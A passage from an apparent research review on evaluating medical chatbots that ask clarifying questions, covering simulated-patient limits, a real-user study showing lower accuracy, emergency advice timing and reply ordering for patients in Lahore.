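Simulated patients may make clarifying questions look more effective than they are. In Abbasian and colleagues' study, the simulated patient always gave a correct yes-or-no answer, and the program used each answer to rule out diagnoses. If a real patient answered each question correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, she would get all five right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Abbasian and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to a single wrong answer and that patients may not tolerate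 so many questions.

Zhu and colleagues' simulated patients are more varied. Many are distressed, and in some cases a relative speaks for the patient. But only 5.9 per cent of the public cases have a speaker with limited health literacy, compared with 31.7 per cent of a separate set the researchers built from real Chinese consultations. The public cases may therefore be easier than conversations with the Lahore patients, many of whom have had little schooling.

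Results with real users can be much worse. Hua and colleagues cite a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, in which language models working alone identified the right condition in 94.9 per cent of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. Users may have answered clarifying questions poorly, but they may also have left out facts or misread the advice. Before relying on a simulated patient, researchers should compare its replies with those of women at the hospital, including how often each says "I don't know".

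In an emergency, a model that asks questions before giving any advice could delay care. Hua and colleagues did not count emergency warnings as premature advice, and they note that limited early guidance can be reasonable. When a patient in their study wrote "chest hurt", all three models listed emergency warning signs and then asked questions, even without the special instruction. A test that penalised any advice given before a question would wrongly penalise these responses.

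The order and length of a reply also matter. Hua and colleagues print a ChatGPT reply to a vomiting patient that covers possible causes and home care, then lists warning signs, and puts its questions at the end. A patient in pain might stop reading before she reached them. For a woman with a rasoli and a missed period, a better reply would first tell her to go to hospital today because the pregnancy could be outside the womb, then ask one short question about pain or bleeding. The grader should record the advice and the question separately, so that the model gets credit for both.
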